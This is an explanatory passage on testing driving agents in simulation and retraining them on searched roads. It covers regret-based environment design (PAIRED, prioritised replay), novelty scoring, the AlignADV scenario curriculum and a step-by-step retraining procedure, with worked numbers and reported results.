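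Road searches meet some of these needs. The practitioners particularly valued a method that uses a car's braking and acceleration limits to work out the hardest situation it could still manage, because differences between versions of a system are easiest to see near those limits. A road search that keeps bends just within the friction limit does the same for cornering. Road shape also takes fewer parameters to describe than traffic, and tests on an empty road give more repeatable results.

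Realism is harder to achieve, because most generators produce roads that nobody would build. Much of the evidence comes from BeamNG.AI, which isn't the kind of single network that the practitioners were asking about. A list of failing roads, however varied, also doesn't show that testing is complete. Song and colleagues say that to show this, the field still has to decide what to cover, how to measure coverage and how coverage relates to safety.

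The company already uses techniques similar to one of the reviewed methods, subset simulation, which estimates rare failure rates in steps. In the running example, a tester might find that 10% of ordinary bends produce an error above 0.45 m, 10% of those exceed 0.60 m, and 10% of those exceed 0.75 m. Multiplying the three gives a failure rate of 0.1%, and the event at each step is common enough to measure in a few hundred runs. The practitioners warned that this too becomes difficult with many parameters. The method also needs a graded score that rises towards failure, so it would not work for an agent that passes most drives comfortably but occasionally goes badly wrong.

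## Training the driving agent on searched roads

After finding real failures, developers can train the agent on them. They can do this once, as when trajectory predictors were fine-tuned on bent roads, or during the search, as in RADIUM's repair step. The methods below instead choose new roads throughout training.

Training on each road changes the agent, so the objective of the search changes too. In the one-bend example, the agent fails at curvatures of 0.025 and above. If training on a bend of 0.028 raises that threshold to 0.029, the agent will pass the bend that the search found. The only fair failures left will be between 0.029 and the friction limit of 0.0305.

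### Why the lowest score is the wrong target

These methods train the agent by reinforcement learning, which adjusts it to increase its total reward, called the return. The table below uses invented numbers to show what goes wrong if the designer, the program that chooses the roads, simply looks for the road with the lowest return. Each road is 100 m long, the car travels at a fixed 15 m/s, and the return is the distance in metres that it covers before leaving its lane.

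| Curvature of the bend | Agent's return | Best achievable return | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.024 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.028 | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.045 | 25 | 30 | 5 |

The lowest return is on the bend of 0.045, which no car can hold at that speed. Training there teaches the agent very little, since every way of steering ends at about the same place. The last column is the regret,

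regret(θ) = R*(θ) − R(θ),

where R(θ) is the agent's average return on road θ and R*(θ) is the highest average return that any driver could get. The highest regret is on the bend of 0.028, where the agent fails and a better driver would not.

If the agent were rewarded only for reaching the end of the road, regret on an undrivable road would be zero. With partial credit, regret can be slightly positive, as in the last row, so the designer still needs to limit curvature.

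Training becomes a game in which the designer tries to raise the agent's regret and the agent tries to lower it. At an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing alone, the agent's worst-case regret is as low as possible. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues prove this for several methods that choose training environments in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), but they stress that training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

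### Estimating the best achievable return

Nobody knows the best achievable return on a new road, so each method needs a substitute. PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) trains a second agent on the same roads and uses

second agent's return − first agent's return.

If the second agent covers 90 m on the bend of 0.028, the estimate is 50, close to the true 60. But if it also runs wide, after 42 m, the estimate is only 2, and the designer has little reason to choose that bend.

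Prioritised level replay needs only one agent. It generates roads at random, scores them and stores the ones with the highest scores for further training. The scores come from a predictor that the agent already has. Many reinforcement learning methods train a value function V(s), which predicts the return still to come from situation s. Its error at time step t is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where r is the reward and γ is a discount slightly below 1. A positive error means that the step went better than predicted. The road's score, called the positive value loss, is

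(1/T) Σₜ max(δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, 0),

where λ further reduces the weight of later errors. Suppose a drive has three steps with errors of 1, 5 and −4, and γλ = 0.9. The sums in brackets are 2.26, 1.4 and −4. The last counts as zero, so the score is 3.66/3 = 1.22. A high score suggests that the agent can sometimes do better on this road than it usually does.

The other estimate Jiang and colleagues describe is the agent's highest return so far on the road minus the predicted return. If the agent once completed the bend of 0.028, for a return of 100, but the value function predicts 40, the estimate is 60.

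All three estimates can miss a road on which the agent always fails in the same way, even though a tester would want that road at the top of the list. The value function learns to predict the failure, the highest return stays low, and a second agent with the same training may share the weakness. A simple remedy in road tests is to compare the agent with the rule-based reference driver used to check failures. If the reference driver covers the full 100 m and the agent covers 40, the regret is at least 60, whatever the value function predicts.

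### How a designer learns without derivatives

PAIRED's designer is itself a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. It builds a road step by step, both agents drive it, and the designer receives the estimated regret G as its reward. The slope of its average reward with respect to the network's weights is

E[G(θ) ∇ log p(θ)],

where p(θ) is the probability that the designer produces road θ. The only derivative here is of the designer's own probabilities, which the program can compute exactly. The simulator supplies G and nothing else, so it may contain jumps or be completely closed. The zeroth-order estimate used in smoothing is a special case. For normal noise of width σ, the derivative of the log probability is z/σ, which gives G z/σ.

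As with smoothing, the training signal is noisy. The designer receives the regret only after finishing the road, so it's hard to work out which of its choices mattered. The two agents also keep changing, so a road that earned a high reward earlier in training may earn none later.

### The racing experiments

Jiang and colleagues tested these methods on an extended version of CarRacing, a simple driving game. The agent sees a 96 by 96 pixel image of the car and track from above, and controls steering, throttle and brake. Each track is a closed loop built from up to 12 Bézier control points, with limits on its curvature. The learned designer places the points one at a time on a 10 by 10 grid. If the 12 points are all in different cells, there are about 5 × 10²³ possible sequences.

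The game divides 1,000 points equally among the pieces of the track. The agent earns a piece's share the first time it drives over that piece and loses 0.1 points per time step, so a full lap in 1,000 steps scores 900. After 5 million training steps, the researchers tested each agent on 20 tracks copied from Formula One circuits. None of these tracks can be drawn with 12 control points, so the agents could not have seen them in training.

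Agents trained with PAIRED did far worse than agents trained on random tracks. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) investigated why and tested two changes in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*. The table combines results from the two studies, and each figure is the mean over the 20 circuits and ten training runs.

| How the training tracks were chosen | Study | Mean return |
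|---|---|---|
| At random | 2021 | 341 |
| PAIRED | 2021 | 19 |
| PAIRED with replay | 2021 | 293 |
| Prioritised replay | 2021 | 408 |
| Prioritised replay, learning only from stored tracks | 2021 | 534 |
| PAIRED with agents that copy each other | 2023 | 220 |
| PAIRED with a bonus for varied choices | 2023 | 498 |
| PAIRED with both changes | 2023 | 641 |

The fifth row describes a variant called robust replay. In both replay versions, about half of the drives were on new random tracks and half on stored ones. Robust replay used the drives on new tracks only to score those tracks, not to train the agent. It trained on half as much data as the other version, yet its return was 126 points higher.

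The theory behind this change gives it less support than the result does. When the agent also learns from random tracks, its worst-case regret at equilibrium can exceed the optimum by up to

2 × (range of possible returns) × (1 − p),

where p is the share of training on tracks chosen for regret. With p = 0.5, the bound equals the whole range of returns and so rules nothing out. With p = 1 it is zero, but only at an equilibrium that training may never reach.

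PAIRED failed because the first of its two agents fell behind the second. Early in training, the designer found tracks that the second agent could drive and the first could not. After that, even simple round tracks produced a large difference in return, so the designer kept making them, and the tracks became much simpler after about 2 million steps. At the end of training, the first agent still could not drive tracks that were easy for the second, although both had used the same algorithm on the same tracks.

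The bonus in the 2023 study rewards the designer and both agents for keeping their choices spread out, which stops the designer from settling too early on one kind of track. Copying adds a penalty that grows with the difference between the two agents' actions, so the weaker agent can learn from the stronger one. Copying alone helped much less than the bonus, probably because it doesn't keep the tracks varied.

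Mediratta and colleagues chose their settings partly by the returns on three of the 20 test circuits (Germany, Italy and Singapore). The results change little without those three, with a mean return over the other 17 of 639 for PAIRED with both changes and 525 for robust replay. The per-track figures for robust replay match those from 2021, so the researchers seem to have reused the earlier runs.

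The ranking from racing doesn't hold in mazes with 25 blocks. There, robust replay solved 64% of test attempts, while PAIRED with the bonus and copying in both directions solved 39%. The best new version, in which only the first agent copies, solved 59%. A developer working with roads therefore can't assume that the best method in racing will also be best on those roads. PAIRED also has to train three networks, and in the mazes of the 2021 study it took about 160 hours, compared with 100 for replay and 40 for random mazes. Robust replay is the easier choice for a first attempt.

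### Adding novelty

Regret can stay high on a road where the agent has nothing left to learn. Suppose a crest hides a bend from the camera until it is too late to brake. A driver with a map slows down in time, so the regret is high, but an agent that sees only the image may already be doing as well as it can. A designer guided by regret will keep choosing this road. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (Teoh, Li and Varakantham, 2025) discusses this problem, called regret stagnation, and proposes also favouring roads that put the agent in unfamiliar situations.

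Their program records recent pairs of situation and action, and fits a Gaussian mixture model, a sum of bell-shaped clouds that shows where those pairs are dense. The novelty of a track is

−(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ),

where x₁ to xₙ are the pairs from a drive on that track and p is their density under the model. If every pair on a familiar track has a density of 0.1, the novelty is 2.3. If every pair on an unusual one has a density of 0.001, it is 6.9. This measures what happened on the drive, so two tracks that look different on a map but lead to the same driving both count as familiar. The program then picks stored tracks with probability

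α × (probability based on novelty) + (1 − α) × (probability based on regret).

Teoh and colleagues ran the methods again on the same 20 circuits, with five training runs of about 5.5 million steps each.

| How the training tracks were chosen | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Lowest return | 99 |
| PAIRED | 105 |
| At random | 214 |
| Robust replay (regret only) | 392 |
| Novelty only | 465 |
| Novelty and regret | 553 |

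As the argument about undrivable roads predicts, choosing for the lowest return did worse than choosing at random.

The combination clearly beat regret alone, but the evidence that novelty alone beats regret is weaker. The published margins, which appear to be standard errors, are 42 and 28 points, so the 73-point difference is only about one and a half times its standard error. In a simulated walking task, novelty alone matched regret with one replay method and did worse with another. Teoh and colleagues therefore recommend using both. Their score of 553 isn't comparable with the 641 from 2023, because robust replay scored 392 in their runs and 534 in the earlier ones, and they didn't run the improved PAIRED.

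When the program also selected for novelty, the stored tracks had as much estimated regret as when it didn't, and sometimes slightly more. The researchers attribute this to value predictions being less reliable in unfamiliar situations, which makes the prediction errors larger. Part of the estimated regret may therefore reflect unfamiliarity, which is still useful for training but isn't evidence that the agent drives the track badly.

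### From racing tracks to roads

CarRacing is a much easier test than the road simulators. Its agent sees the next bend directly from above, whereas a network like Dave-2 has to infer it from a camera on the car. A car in CarRacing can also run wide, come back and still score well, because a drive ends early only if the car goes too far off the track. A developer therefore can't tell from the average return of 641 how often the agent would leave a 3.5 m lane.

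The rewards are dense, meaning the agent earns something for every new piece of track. Jiang and colleagues say this simplifies learning and helps explain why random tracks worked fairly well. An agent rewarded only for finishing would learn nothing from a drive it didn't finish, so the choice of roads would matter more.

Replay also depends on random generation to supply useful roads. In CarRacing, random tracks occasionally include a hairpin, so replay has some hard tracks to store. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, warns that useful environments can become much rarer in random samples as the design space grows. Replay may then need a guided search to find, for example, a road with a long straight, then a crest, then a tight bend.

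Training mostly on hard roads can make an agent forget how to drive easy ones. A store that keeps the highest-regret roads will drop those the agent has mastered, so the program cannot detect it if the agent later loses the skill. After training, PAIRED's first agent could not drive even the original, simpler CarRacing tracks, though it may never have learned to drive them rather than forgotten how.

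The scores of stored roads also go out of date, as the outcomes in DonkeyCar training logs did. Prioritised replay handles this by giving extra weight to roads that the agent hasn't driven recently. In the racing experiments, this weight made up 70% of the selection probability and the score made up 30%, so the agent drove even low-scoring roads again, which updated their scores.

### Tests that are too hard

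*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) presents AlignADV, a method that addresses impossible tests and outdated scores. It changes the movements of other vehicles, not the roads, but both remedies would also apply to road shape.

The researchers started with a program that makes another vehicle drive at the agent. In some of the program's scenarios, a crash is unavoidable, so the agent receives the same large penalty whatever it does and may learn to drive timidly everywhere. To identify these scenarios, the researchers replaced the agent with an expert driver, a rule-based controller that knows in advance where every other vehicle will go. A scenario counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. They then adjusted the program to prefer scenarios that the expert had solved.

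The number of unsolvable scenarios fell from 606 to 20, or from about 4% to 0.1%. The remaining scenarios were about as dangerous as before, with an average minimum time to collision still at 0.58 seconds. The test is lenient because the expert has foresight, so a scenario it can solve may still be impossible for an agent that has to react to what it sees.

Even if only 4% of scenarios are impossible, they can take up much of the training. AlignADV picks each scenario with a weight of 1 minus the agent's predicted chance of success. Suppose a library has 96 solvable scenarios and 4 impossible ones, and the predictions are accurate. When the agent solves half of the solvable ones, the impossible ones receive 4/(4 + 48), or 8%, of the training. When it solves 95%, they receive 4/(4 + 4.8), or 45%. As the agent improves, more of its training goes to scenarios that can't teach it anything. The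 same would happen with undrivable roads.

AlignADV updates its predictions every 25,000 training steps without running the simulator. It feeds the current agent 149 fixed situations and records the agent's steering and acceleration in each. A second network combines these responses with the agent's responses to situations recorded earlier in each scenario. The responses to the fixed situations were enough on their own to predict the average success rate of 146 saved versions of an agent to within about 2 percentage points.

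The library keeps every original scenario, which should reduce forgetting, and at most five altered versions of each. When the program adds a sixth, it deletes the oldest. Mei and colleagues trained on 382 scenarios, kept 98 others for testing, and report that the method needed up to 40.6% fewer training steps than the alternatives. This figure is the best case for the complete method, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction came from removing impossible tests.

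### A retraining round

A developer with a closed road simulator can combine these ideas as follows. The numbers are starting points, not tested settings.

1. **Reserve the test roads.** Before any search, draw 300 random valid roads for the final test and a separate 100 for choosing settings. Keep near-copies of these roads out of training. If possible, take some of the test roads from a different generator, so that the test can show whether the agent has learned more than one generator's habits.

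2. **Search and check.** Search for failures of the current agent and confirm them with reruns and the reference driver. Train only on roads that the reference driver completes. Its return minus the agent's gives a minimum for the regret.

3. **Mix the training roads.** Use about half ordinary roads and half failing ones, and limit how many come from any one cluster of failures. A network trained to imitate recorded steering, like Dave-2, needs correct steering angles as well as rewards or verdicts. The reference driver can supply them, including from positions where the car has already drifted off centre.

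4. **Refresh the set.** After each stretch of training, run the agent again on the stored roads. Give less weight to those it now passes repeatedly, but keep a sample of them in the mix. Also run the 100 roads reserved for choosing settings. If the agent starts failing ones it used to pass, raise the share of ordinary roads.

5. **Search again.** Give a new search the same number of runs against the retrained agent. The old list of failures can't provide a fair comparison, because the original agent fails on all of it by selection. A different agent that was no better overall would probably pass many of those roads.

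6. **Run the final test once.** Drive both agents on the 300 reserved roads, which takes about six hours at 35 seconds a run. Compare them road by road. Suppose the new agent passes 10 roads that the old one failed, fails 2 that the old one passed, and matches it on the other 288. If the agents were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The 2 new failures deserve a look even if the total has improved. If the developer changes the agent after seeing these results, the next final test needs new roads.
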